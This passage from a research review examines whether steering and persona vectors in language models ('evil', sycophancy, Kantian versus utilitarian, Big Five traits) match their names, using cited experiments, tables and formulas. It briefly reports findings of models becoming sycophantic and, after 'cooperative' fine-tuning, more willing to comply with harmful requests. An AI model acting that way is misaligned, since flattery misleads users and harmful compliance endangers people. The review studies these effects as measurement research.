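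The result for sycophancy is weaker. Answers prompted to be "warm but not sycophantic" again projected strongly, and the judge's score for sycophancy fell from 89.13 to 55.37, still above the recipe's cut-off of 50. Either the prompt failed to remove the sycophancy, or the judge scores some ordinary warmth as sycophantic. In both cases, the strong projection is less surprising than it was for dread.

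Hallucination scores did not fall much. Qwen's mystical answers tended to correct a false claim and then play along with it. One, for example, said that John F. Kennedy never met aliens, then invited the user to imagine that he had. The judge counted this as hallucination, though a reader might call it fiction, so this case gives more reason to doubt the judge's rubric than to rename the vector.

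### How much the prompts matter

The "evil" vector came from five fairly plain instructions, while the dreadful answers came from one detailed prompt. A detailed prompt could produce more extreme and uniform answers, which would separate them further from ordinary ones. The researcher acknowledges this and advises against reading much into whether the dreadful answers projected more strongly than the steered ones. The comparison with the "evil but not dreadful" answers is fairer because they also came from one detailed prompt.

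The choice of instructions could affect the vector too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that vectors made with different prompt wordings point in different directions but steer about equally well. Five other instructions for "evil" might therefore have produced a vector that contained less dread and got a similar score from the judge. The experiment shows that the standard instructions can produce an "evil" vector that contains dread, at least in this seven-billion-parameter model. Finding out whether such vectors usually contain dread would require testing several sets of instructions and models of other sizes.

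### Whether to believe the model's description

Hewitt and colleagues accept in their position paper that new words do not solve the problem of whether an explanation reflects the model's actual concepts (faithfulness). Later experiments give several reasons to be careful.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word to make Gemma produce single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, its output included "lack" and a false claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". But when they asked for "a lack answer" to other questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash also gave much shorter answers. They call such words machine-only synonyms. If "dread" is partly a machine-only synonym, it could have the right effect on Qwen without meaning what a human reader takes it to mean.

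Some descriptions also seem to reflect the word that training started from. Hewitt and colleagues started several of their new embeddings from the embedding of "single". The synonyms for their flattery word included "unique", "individual" and "unmatched", and those for a word that made the model overuse "like" included "solitary" and "lone". These look more like synonyms for "single" than for the behaviour. The starting word is a less likely explanation for dread, because the model described the token from the prompted answers as evil, and if both tokens started from the same word, that word can't explain the difference between them.

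A model can also learn to follow a new word in instructions without learning to recognise the quality it refers to. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested whether models could recognise a quality in unfamiliar text by its new word and consistently pick out which of two texts had more of it. Words trained only through requests of the form "Give me a ~z answer" failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training method. Words trained with direct questions, such as whether a text contains ~z, passed in 17 of 18 runs. It would be better to train a version of the dread token with such questions before asking the model what the word means.

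Africa and Holmes also found that a model's own synonyms for a new word did not bring its activations close to those the word produced. This result is less directly relevant to the dread experiment because they measured it after fine-tuning the models with the word in place. On two of their three models, it was the fine-tuning that moved the word away from ordinary text.

The general theme of a description may be more reliable than its details. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained a token to stand for a fictional tower in Montevideo. The model correctly identified it as a famous tower in that part of the world, but placed it sometimes in Montevideo and sometimes in Buenos Aires. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern with a word for child-friendly answers. Mistral gave sensible synonyms such as "childlike" and "simple", but its descriptions sometimes included made-up words such as "Poornessily".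 By analogy, the general theme of dread deserves more trust than the detail "masochistic".

The follow-up test is better evidence against the label "evil" than the model's description. In the test, a group of non-evil answers projected strongly on the vector, which would count against the label even if the model had suggested dread by accident. The description helped the researcher choose which group to test.

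A serious weakness of the description is that it treats evil as minor. Answers written with the dread token scored 80.21 for evil, so the description leaves out much of what the token does. The researcher explains the score by saying that dread leads to evil in this model, but the token may instead carry both, with the model mentioning mostly dread. Prompting the model for dread without telling it to avoid evil would help decide between these explanations. If the answers were still evil, the researcher's explanation would be much more plausible.

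### Whether "dread" is a better label

"Dread" is also an everyday word, and putting it in a prompt selects the answers just as "evil" did. One of the "dreadful but not evil" answers, to a user who wanted advice on becoming powerful, called power "a grim mirage" and continued in the same ornate style, which made it melodramatic as well as dreadful. A reader of the experiment suggested that someone who talked like the text behind the "evil" vector would seem more dramatic or "emo" than evil. To separate dread from melodrama, a researcher could compare cheerful answers in florid prose with bleak answers in plain prose.

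Playing any role might also raise the projection onto this vector, as it could for every persona vector. A good test would be to have the model play a cheerful pirate. If the pirate's answers projected as strongly as the dreadful ones, "dread" would be no better a name than "evil".

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would probably advise against choosing either word. They discuss a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They suggest writing its label as "sentiment" with a small M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out yet. Marking an "evil" vector the same way would discourage people from reading too much into the name, but a developer still wouldn't know what a high reading means.

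The experiment also does not show that Qwen lacks a direction closer to evil. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues patterns in language models' activations, lists a pattern in the same model, which an automatic labeller named "Evil". It is unknown whether this pattern resembles the persona vector.

A developer who uses the vector to screen training data might throw out a despairing diary or a ghost story because it gets a high "evil" reading, even though it contains no malice. Renaming the vector "dread" would cause the opposite mistake, because evil text that conveys no dread can also get a high reading.

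## Kantian and utilitarian vectors that do the same thing

The dread experiment tested one vector on answers that showed a rival quality. A stricter test is to build a second vector for the rival quality in the same way and check whether the two vectors have different effects. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) applies this test to two ethical theories, Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. For a Kantian, whether an act is right depends on the rule behind it, while for an act utilitarian it depends on how much welfare results.

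Kantian and utilitarian ethics suit the test because they often differ more in their reasons than in their verdicts. A Kantian might refuse to deceive a friend because deception treats a person merely as a means, while a utilitarian might refuse because the lie would reduce overall welfare. A vector should therefore be called "Kantian" only if it brings out Kantian reasons in particular, not just more talk about ethics.

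### The competing-target test

The researcher makes a Kantian vector $v_K$ and a utilitarian vector $v_U$ from the same dilemmas with the same recipe, steers the model with each, and has a judge score every answer for both frameworks. Let $Y_F(q)$ be an answer's score for framework $F$, from 0 to 1, when the researcher applies $q$, which can be a vector or an instruction in the prompt. Let $\Delta_F(q)$ be the change in that score from the model's ordinary answer. If $t$ is the target framework and $t'$ is its rival, the selectivity of $q$ is

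$$\text{Sel}(q) = \Delta_t(q) - \Delta_{t'}(q)$$

and the specificity of the target's vector is

$$\text{Spec}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_{t'})$$

Selectivity compares two scores under one vector, and specificity compares one score under two vectors. The two measures are equal when averaged over both frameworks, because the scores of the ordinary answers cancel out.

Suppose the Kantian vector and the utilitarian vector each raise the Kantian score from 0.4 to 0.7. This increase meets the usual standard for calling the first vector Kantian, but its specificity is zero because the utilitarian vector has the same effect. Comparing the Kantian vector with a random one would not reveal this, because a random vector contains no request for ethical reasoning.

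The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, gives an answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for using a framework's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting the conclusion with it. The score is the total divided by six. An answer gets no credit for merely naming a framework.

Xu and Sun used an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference between two vectors large enough to matter, because finding no clear difference could just mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. They set the margin in advance at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half of one rubric point. A pair of vectors counts as equivalent if the upper 95% confidence bound on its average specificity is below the margin and a second statistical test gives the same result.

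The test also needs a positive control to show that the judge can tell the frameworks apart when the answers differ. Here the control is to prompt the model for a Kantian or utilitarian answer.

### What happened on the held-out dilemmas

Xu and Sun used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32, under two instructions. The neutral instruction was to make a decision and give reasons, and the other was to do the same under a particular framework, which it defined. They computed vectors from the two sets of activations in three ways: averaging the differences between them, finding the main direction of those differences, and training a classifier to separate the sets. With two frameworks, two sources of dilemmas, two samples from each source and two positions for the instruction, this made 48 vectors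 per model.

They then tested the vectors on eight dilemmas not used to build them. The specificity row below gives the highest upper bound among the six combinations of method and positive steering strength, and the last two rows cover only the vectors made by averaging.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of naming a framework in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Selectivity of also defining it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
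| Highest upper bound on the vectors' specificity | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pairs with identical answers, weaker steering | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| Pairs with identical answers, stronger steering | 5% | 8% | 31% |

Prompting separated the frameworks by 0.75 to 1 point on a score with a total range of 1 point. No vector pair reached the margin. Many pairs gave word-for-word identical answers, which is evidence of equivalence that doesn't depend on the judge. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these identical answers differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered answer, which shows only that the steering was too weak to change the answer.

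In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's ordinary answer was to follow the policy, and it scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When instructed to answer as a Kantian, OLMo wrote about universal laws, and its answer scored 1.00 for Kantian reasoning and 0.00 for utilitarian reasoning, a selectivity of 1. With either vector, the answer differed from the ordinary one only in a few words near the end, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

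That example also shows a weakness in the scoring, because the ordinary answer got five of the six possible Kantian points for general remarks about honesty and due process. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave lower Kantian scores overall, and they correlated with the first judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model. The correlations for utilitarian scores were higher, at 0.43 to 0.68. Still, every vector scored by both judges fell below the margin on both sets of scores, and prompting separated the frameworks on both.

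The weak steering is a more serious objection. Even the stronger setting added a vector only a sixth to a half as long as the average shift the instruction produces, and two vectors that barely affect the answers will always look alike. Xu and Sun also tried averaged vectors at their full natural length and at twice that length. At full length, the average specificity was 0.03 in Llama, 0.02 in OLMo and 0.02 in Qwen, though the OLMo and Qwen results were too uncertain to rule out a difference of 1/12. At double length, it was 0.06, 0.14 and 0.05. The 0.14 in OLMo exceeds the 1/12 margin, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, and the answers became noticeably worse. Stronger steering did not reveal a vector that made answers utilitarian.

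Conventional checks on the four dilemmas that Xu and Sun used to plan the experiment would have been misleading. Three combinations of method and strength passed them, raising the score for their intended framework by 0.09 or 0.10, but slightly lowered that score on the held-out dilemmas.

### The shared part and the specific part

Any two vectors can be split into what they have in common and what separates them:

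$$s = \frac{v_K + v_U}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{v_K - v_U}{2}$$

Then $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, the squared lengths of the parts are

$$\lVert d \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + 1 - 2c}{4} = \frac{1 - c}{2}, \qquad \lVert s \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

The length of the specific part is therefore $\rho = \sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. Xu and Sun measured it as 0.22 in Llama and Qwen and 0.28 in OLMo. At a typical value of 0.25, the cosine is $1 - 2(0.25)^2 = 0.875$. The specific part then holds $0.25^2$, about 6%, of each vector's squared length, and the part shared by the Kantian and utilitarian vectors holds the other 94%.

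This limits how differently the two vectors can behave. For small doses, the pair's average specificity is about $\rho$ times the selectivity of an equally strong push along $d$ alone. If that selectivity were 0.3, for example, the pair's average specificity would be only about 0.075, just under the margin.

Steering with $d$ alone, at its natural length, recovered only about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no more than a random direction did. At larger doses it recovered between a quarter and four tenths before the answers deteriorated. The large shared part $s$ therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the specific part $d$ is also fairly weak by itself.

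Another experiment suggests why. Xu and Sun copied the activations at the last token of a prompt that requested a framework into the same position of a neutral prompt, at every layer. The model then gave the same probabilities for its next token as it would have under the real request, but the full answer recovered at most 2% of prompting's selectivity. As the model writes, it can use the activations at all the earlier tokens, including those of the instruction, and a vector recorded at the last token leaves these out.

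Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report much better control over the same two frameworks. They also look for directions that separate the frameworks, but they use a method designed to stop shared variation from dominating, and they steer at several layers. Their main measure counts an answer as utilitarian if it mentions "utilitarian" or "utilitarianism" and not the deontological equivalents. They also use the framework's name to choose which parts of the network to change, looking for those that line up with the first token of a word such as "deontology". A vector that mostly changed which theory the model named could therefore score very well on this measure and earn no credit under Xu and Sun's rubric. Yuan and colleagues also report human ratings that support their result, and they used different models, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

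### What the shared part is

Xu and Sun describe the shared part as a request to apply some framework. The Kantian instruction contains this request and specifies which framework to apply, while the neutral instruction does neither. Subtracting their activations captures both differences, but the vector is named only for the choice of framework.

To check this, they recorded activations under two instructions. One told the model to apply an unnamed ethical framework. The other was neutral and padded with a non-moral paragraph as long as the frameworks' definitions. In every model, $s$ was closer to the shift from the unnamed framework than to the shift from the padding. The vectors for three more ethical theories, including Aristotle's virtue ethics, also pointed in mostly the same direction as the original two.

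The request does not seem to be specifically ethical. Xu and Sun also asked the models to reason from an economic or a legal perspective, and the two resulting vectors shared a part whose cosine with the ethical $s$ was about 0.7. Renaming the Kantian vector "ethical reasoning" would therefore be a mistake too. "Answer from a stated point of view" might be a more accurate name.

However, these comparisons show only what the instructions have in common inside the model. If adding $s$ worked like a real request for a framework, it should make answers apply frameworks more. Instead, it moved them towards Kantian reasoning relative to utilitarian reasoning, by between a seventh and a third of prompting's selectivity. A random direction of the same length moved them by about a tenth, because it damaged utilitarian reasoning more than Kantian reasoning. The effect of $s$ was clearly larger than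 this only in OLMo. The label "request" is therefore a better description of how the vector arose than of what it does.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a similar pattern in 13 models and six moral systems. Each system had its own direction, but researchers could largely substitute one direction for another when changing the models' behaviour. The paper interprets what the systems share as endorsement, roughly whether the model approves of something, rather than as a request. The two interpretations may describe different things, because Xu and Sun compared a framework with no framework, while the directions in the other work came from comparing frameworks with each other.

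It is unclear how far the result applies to persona vectors, which are computed from the tokens of the answer rather than the end of the prompt. The opposing prompt used to compute them also assigns a role, that of a helpful assistant, so the request to play a role could partly cancel out. But a chat model is helpful by default, so the opposing prompt is nearly neutral, and much of the request could remain in the vector.

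### Two tones that the method separates

Xu and Sun repeated the procedure with an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, and this time it worked. The cosine between the tone vectors was 0.2 to 0.5, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for the frameworks. If the two tone vectors are about equally long, the part specific to each tone makes up between a quarter and two fifths of its vector's squared length.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
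|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of asking for a tone in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Specificity of the tone vectors, natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Specificity of the tone vectors, double length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Each vector moved answers towards its own tone, and at double length the pair passed the margin in every model according to both judges. So the recipe can work with a single position, and vectors as well as prompts can pass the competing-target test.

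Tone is probably an easier case, though. Optimism and pessimism are opposites, so pushing towards one pushes away from the other, whereas a single answer can give both Kantian and utilitarian reasons. The doubts about "evil" are more like those about the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, because an answer can easily be evil, theatrical and full of dread at once.

### What a contrast varies and what its name says

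Xu and Sun conclude that a vector controls whatever differs between the examples in its contrast set, which may be more than the trait it is named after. Other researchers have found the same problem with contrasts that looked precise.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, where A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". A vector that seems to push the model towards "expected" might instead push it towards the letter C. To test this, they kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant. In one version, A meant "expected", B meant "taboo" and C meant "normal". On average, steering then favoured the old letters by 3.00 (on a logarithmic scale) and disfavoured the intended judgements by 0.33. With the original meanings, steering had favoured both by 4.63, so the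 usual test could not have distinguished the two effects. On another data set, Social Chemistry 101, steering favoured the meaning more than the letter, so the problem depends on the data set.

Comparing two rivals directly removes what they share, but it can still leave more than one difference. The online post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector made by telling Qwen3.6-27B either that a script would check its answer or that a person would rate it. A commenter pointed out that the script prompt also rewarded correct answers while the person prompt rewarded good ones, and made new prompts that varied the grader and the standard separately. The original vector had a cosine of 0.76 with the difference between correctness and quality, and 0.66 with the difference between machine and human graders, which is the only difference the name "automated grader"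 describes.

One response is to name a direction after the contrast itself. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found a direction that separates moral questions about a social rule from moral questions about outcomes. Shi calls them "rule-based" and "consequence-based" rather than "deontological" and "utilitarian", because the model has only "distinguished two ways of being asked". Even these names may overstate what the direction represents. On 32 questions with new wording, a classifier trained on the activations identified the type of 19 (59.4%), while guessing would get about 16 right and a simple keyword search got 24. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, also found that classifiers trained to recognise moral judgements under different frameworks relied partly on surface features of the question templates.

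A well-known safety result has the same ambiguity. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless requests and named the resulting direction "refusal". Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) built a direction the same way in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, but called it a "harmfulness direction". Both names fit the contrast, because chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

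Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmless requests that a model had refused and harmful ones that it had answered. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after some formatting tokens, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1. The same harmful and harmless requests could therefore give a direction that mostly represents harmfulness or one that mostly represents refusal, depending on which token the researcher records.

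## Big Five vectors and the structure of the word list

Researchers chose words such as "evil" and "Kantian" to control or measure something in particular. The Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) have a better claim to be the right categories, because psychologists arrived at them by analysing how hundreds of trait words go together. Researchers steer language models with these traits for many purposes, including changing how much risk a model takes. Finding five separate directions that match the traits would not independently confirm the labels, because the psychologists also started from words, and language models learn from text that uses the same words.

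### Where the five factors come from

The lexical hypothesis holds that people coin words for the differences between people that matter to them, so a language's trait words should be a good guide to how personalities differ. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) describes how psychologists have used this idea. Psychologists first choose a list of adjectives. Allport and Odbert counted almost 18,000 English terms in 1936, so later researchers cut the list to a few hundred, mostly by their own judgement of which words were redundant, ambiguous or irrelevant. Psychologists then ask people to rate themselves or others on each word, and use factor analysis to find a few underlying dimensions that would explain why some ratings rise and fall together. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, for example, a single factor might explain both ratings,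 and a psychologist might name it extraversion.

The choice of words can change which factors appear. Cutler and Condon avoided most of that choice, and the need for a survey, by measuring how similar adjectives are within language models. They compared the resulting factors with those from people's ratings on 435 adjectives. The first three factors matched at 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. Text alone therefore contains a good part of the structure that psychologists found in surveys.

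A Big Five direction in a model could reflect what trait words mean, how people differ, or how the model's own behaviour varies. Supporters of the lexical hypothesis would argue that word meanings and human differences have the same structure, because people invented the words to describe the differences. Even if they are right, this argument doesn't apply to variation in a model's behaviour, which the words were not invented to describe.

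Researchers can also analyse trait vectors much as they analyse ratings. Lu and colleagues made vectors for 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic", and looked for the main dimensions along which the vectors differ. This method can reveal unexpected groupings, but only among traits on the list.

### Effective rank

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, compared vectors for three sets of traits in three families of models. The Big Five and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular test with four axes such as thinking versus feeling, both gave nearly perpendicular vectors, with an effective rank of 97–99%. The third set, an ad hoc list of traits, had an effective rank of 85%.

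Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors covers. In one common version, the researcher scales $k$ vectors to length 1, stacks them as the rows of a matrix, and computes the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$. These describe how spread out the set is along each of $k$ perpendicular axes. Then

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

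Five perpendicular vectors have equal singular values and an effective rank of 5, or 100% of the maximum. Five copies of one vector have a single nonzero singular value and an effective rank of 1, or 20%.

Directions can overlap a lot and still score near 100%. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of −0.554 between its agreeableness and neuroticism directions. If every other pair among the five were perpendicular, the formula would still give 98%. If every pair had a cosine of 0.3, it would give 97%. A stricter version that squares the singular values first would give only 86% in the second case, so the percentages mean little unless the formula is stated.

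Even if the five vectors were truly independent, that would be weak evidence that their names are accurate. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so five vectors unrelated to personality would score close to 100% too. The MBTI also scores high, though Cho and Cheong (2026) acknowledge in *Personality Latents* that it has less scientific support than the Big Five.

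The workshop paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the framework's design and not on the model. This fits the worry about circularity, because psychologists chose the Big Five partly for how little the traits overlap, and prompts written from their definitions can carry that separation into the vectors. *Persona Cartography* (2026) fine-tuned models to show individual Big Five traits and made the separation explicit. Its instructions describe an assistant that is high or low in one trait and does not vary on the others.

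### Perpendicular vectors with overlapping effects

*PERSONA* also describes its trait vectors as "approximately orthogonal" (close to perpendicular). But in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) found substantial overlap among Big Five vectors made from text labelled high or low in each trait. They then made the five vectors exactly perpendicular and compared steering with the original and perpendicular versions. GPT-4o-mini scored answers to interview questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the score under positive steering minus the score under negative steering in Llama-3-8B, so the largest possible effect is 4.

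| Vector | Own trait, original | Largest effect on another trait, original | Own trait, perpendicular | Largest effect on another trait, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
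| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The original "openness" vector lowered neuroticism by more than it raised openness. Even after the vectors were made perpendicular, the agreeableness vector raised openness by 2.89, almost as much as the openness vector did (2.90). The specificity that Xu and Sun measured for ethical frameworks would therefore be almost zero for openness against agreeableness. The label "agreeableness" fits its vector better, since that vector raised agreeableness by 3.67 and the openness vector raised it by 2.70. In Ministral-8B, the original neuroticism vector raised neuroticism by only 0.7 and lowered extraversion by 1.2.

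Perpendicular vectors can have overlapping effects because the angle between two vectors doesn't determine how the rest of the model responds to them. Suppose that, for small changes, the score for trait $j$ rises along some direction $w_j$. Steering with the vector for trait $i$ then changes that score by

$$\Delta_j = \alpha\,(w_j \cdot v_i)$$

Making $v_i$ perpendicular to $v_j$ does not make it perpendicular to $w_j$, the direction along which the score for trait $j$ rises. For example, if the openness vector is (1, 0), the agreeableness vector is (0, 1), and the agreeableness score rises along (0.6, 0.8), then the openness vector has three quarters of the agreeableness vector's effect on that score.

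The workshop paper similarly found that removing the remaining overlap between its vectors had a negligible effect on the models' behaviour. This result is more informative for the ad hoc list than for the Big Five and MBTI vectors, which had little overlap to remove. Both papers found that perpendicular vectors do not guarantee separate behaviour, but they differ on how much the original vectors overlap. That difference could depend on the models, the texts in the contrast sets, and whether a researcher measures overlap by effective rank or by individual cosines.

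Some of the overlap may also come from the judge, since a language model might give a warm, confident answer high marks on every trait except neuroticism, much as the schoolchildren in Campbell and Fiske's example gave classmates they liked high marks for several virtues. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim suggest that their vectors move the model along a broader social axis. If so, "likeable" might be a better name than "openness" for much of what the openness vector does.

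### Directions fitted to a questionnaire

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, replaced the usual two-group contrast with questionnaire scores. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and to explain each answer. They then gave the explanations back to the model as a description of the character, asked it unrelated questions, and recorded its activations. For each trait, they used linear regression to find the direction $w$ that best predicted a character's score $s$ from the activation $a$:

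$$s = w \cdot a + b + \text{error}$$

The five directions were nearly perpendicular. Frising and Balcells then prompted the model to answer in keeping with one adjective at a time, using adjectives that psychologists already associate with one end of a trait. Projections onto the directions cleanly separated the adjectives at the two ends, most clearly in the middle to late layers.

This shows that the directions do not depend on the exact wording of the questionnaire or on the particular characters. But it is a weak check on the labels, because psychologists designed the questionnaire to measure factors they had found by analysing adjectives. "I like order" and "orderly" express the same idea, so a model that handles English well should treat them alike. Llama also supplied the characters' scores, their descriptions and the activations, so no human data went into the fit.

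Steering is a harder test, and the results were weaker. The best vectors reliably changed which statements the model chose from a list of extraverted and introverted ones. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect on the choices. Even without such a description, steering barely changed the model's answers to open-ended questions.

### Comparisons with human traits

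Another test of the labels is whether the directions are related to one another as the traits are in people. This is close to Cronbach and Meehl's idea that a trait's relations to other traits help define it. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) used answers from 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires with 16 subscales. Five subscales measured the Big Five, with two questions each, and others measured loneliness, life satisfaction and several kinds of empathy.

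The direction for each subscale was made by giving a model a full set of 114 questionnaire answers, with the answers for that subscale set to their highest or lowest values and the rest chosen at random. The cosines between the 16 directions were then compared with the correlations between the students' scores. The two sets of numbers correlated at 0.66 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 0.37 in Llama-8B-Instruct, but only 0.13 in the version of the Qwen model without instruction tuning.

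Similar wording in the questions doesn't seem to explain the match, since adjusting for it reduced the average correlation across 14 models only from 0.115 to 0.113. But a model could have learned from text that lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their control does not rule out such associations.

They also steered Llama-8B-Instruct and measured how each direction changed its questionnaire answers. They subtracted each direction's average effect and each subscale's average response, so that a direction that raised every score equally would not count as a match. The remaining effects correlated with the human pattern at 0.28 (p = 0.009) for directions found by regression and at 0.14 (p = 0.216) for those found by contrast. The second correlation is not statistically significant, but its test was also less sensitive because only nine of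 the contrastive directions were reliable enough to use.

The higher figure may be inflated because Hsu and colleagues fitted the regression directions to the students' real scores, which already contained the human correlations. If lonely students were also less satisfied with life, a regression for loneliness could pick up signs of low satisfaction. The contrastive method avoids this by randomising all the other answers. Even without this leak, a correlation of 0.28 would mean that the human pattern accounted for only about 8% of the variation in steering effects. Those effects were also measured through questionnaire answers, which may not reflect how the model behaves elsewhere.

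Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured longer answers instead. They fine-tuned three models to show each of 24 traits and had a judge score how the other traits changed. To get a prediction based on human psychology, they asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to estimate how strongly the nearest human traits correlate. These estimates correlated with the observed changes at about 0.32, slightly lower than the roughly 0.35 for forecasts Claude made without being given a theory. Results from the other two models predicted each model's changes much better, at 0.71, so the changes are fairly regular even though human psychology predicts them poorly.

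Some of the changes were contrary to what human psychology would suggest. Training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to comply with harmful requests. These changes would probably not have occurred if the model's behavior had followed the usual associations of the word "cooperative". A direction named "cooperation" could therefore affect cooperation as intended and still mislead a developer about its other effects.

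### Looking for traits without the word list

Researchers have also tested whether the five factors appear when models answer personality questionnaires as themselves. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave 244 models a Big Five questionnaire adapted for language models. Their answers did not produce five factors. Four traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that models' answers fail to reproduce the five-factor structure.

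This weakens the case for reading a projection as the model's own personality, as Ma and colleagues do when they grade models on the Big Five. A direction that describes the characters a model can play may be a poor guide to how the model usually behaves. Big Five directions could still exist, because one model can play thousands of characters and might use separate directions for their traits, even if all models give much the same answers when they answer as themselves.

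Cho and Cheong represented each person by a list of 128 numbers, learned without personality labels by making a language model better at predicting that person's writing. They then used MBTI labels to find a direction for each of the four MBTI axes, and these directions were nearly perpendicular. But none of the ten main dimensions along which people differed correlated significantly with any MBTI axis. Someone without the labels who looked for the largest differences between people would probably have found something other than these traits, perhaps topic or style.

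*Persona Cartography* comes closer to starting from a model's behaviour. It generated 2,500 conversations between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and simulated users with varied personalities and situations, gave the model a 72-item questionnaire after each conversation, and ran a factor analysis on the answers. It named the four resulting factors Tone, Initiative, Didacticism and Epistemic Caution. None of these is a Big Five trait, and the factors partly reappeared in other models. However, someone still had to write the questionnaire, so the factors could reflect the choice of questions as well as the conversations.

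A check that does not depend on the word list would need to derive its factors from behaviour. A researcher could collect many ordinary conversations and count things that require no judgement about personality, such as how often the model refuses, asks a question, corrects the user or changes its answer under pressure. The researcher would still have to choose what to count, but could do so without a list of traits. After a factor analysis of the counts, people who had not seen any trait vectors could describe the factors. The researcher could then test whether projections onto the "extraversion" vector predicted a model's position on one of those factors in new conversations, and did so better than projections onto the other four trait vectors.

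## Concept vectors from stories, with the trait words taken out

If the trait word causes the circularity, researchers could keep it out of the texts they compare. Moskvoretskii and colleagues partly did this, though for a practical reason. They wanted to know when persona vectors form during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. A model at that stage doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they couldn't tell it to be an evil assistant. Instead, they described a character called Alex, who speaks "with a quiet malice" and enjoys causing pain, and added an unfinished sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They then computed the vector from the model's continuations.

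The published sample description doesn't contain the word "evil", but it closely follows the standard definition of the trait, including the satisfaction in human pain. The judge's prompt still named the trait, so the category determined both what the texts described and which continuations counted.

A control experiment counters one version of the circularity charge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues shuffled the labels on the same continuations and made vectors from the shuffled groups. These vectors had almost no effect on trait scores, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. Steering therefore depends on the contrast between the original groups.

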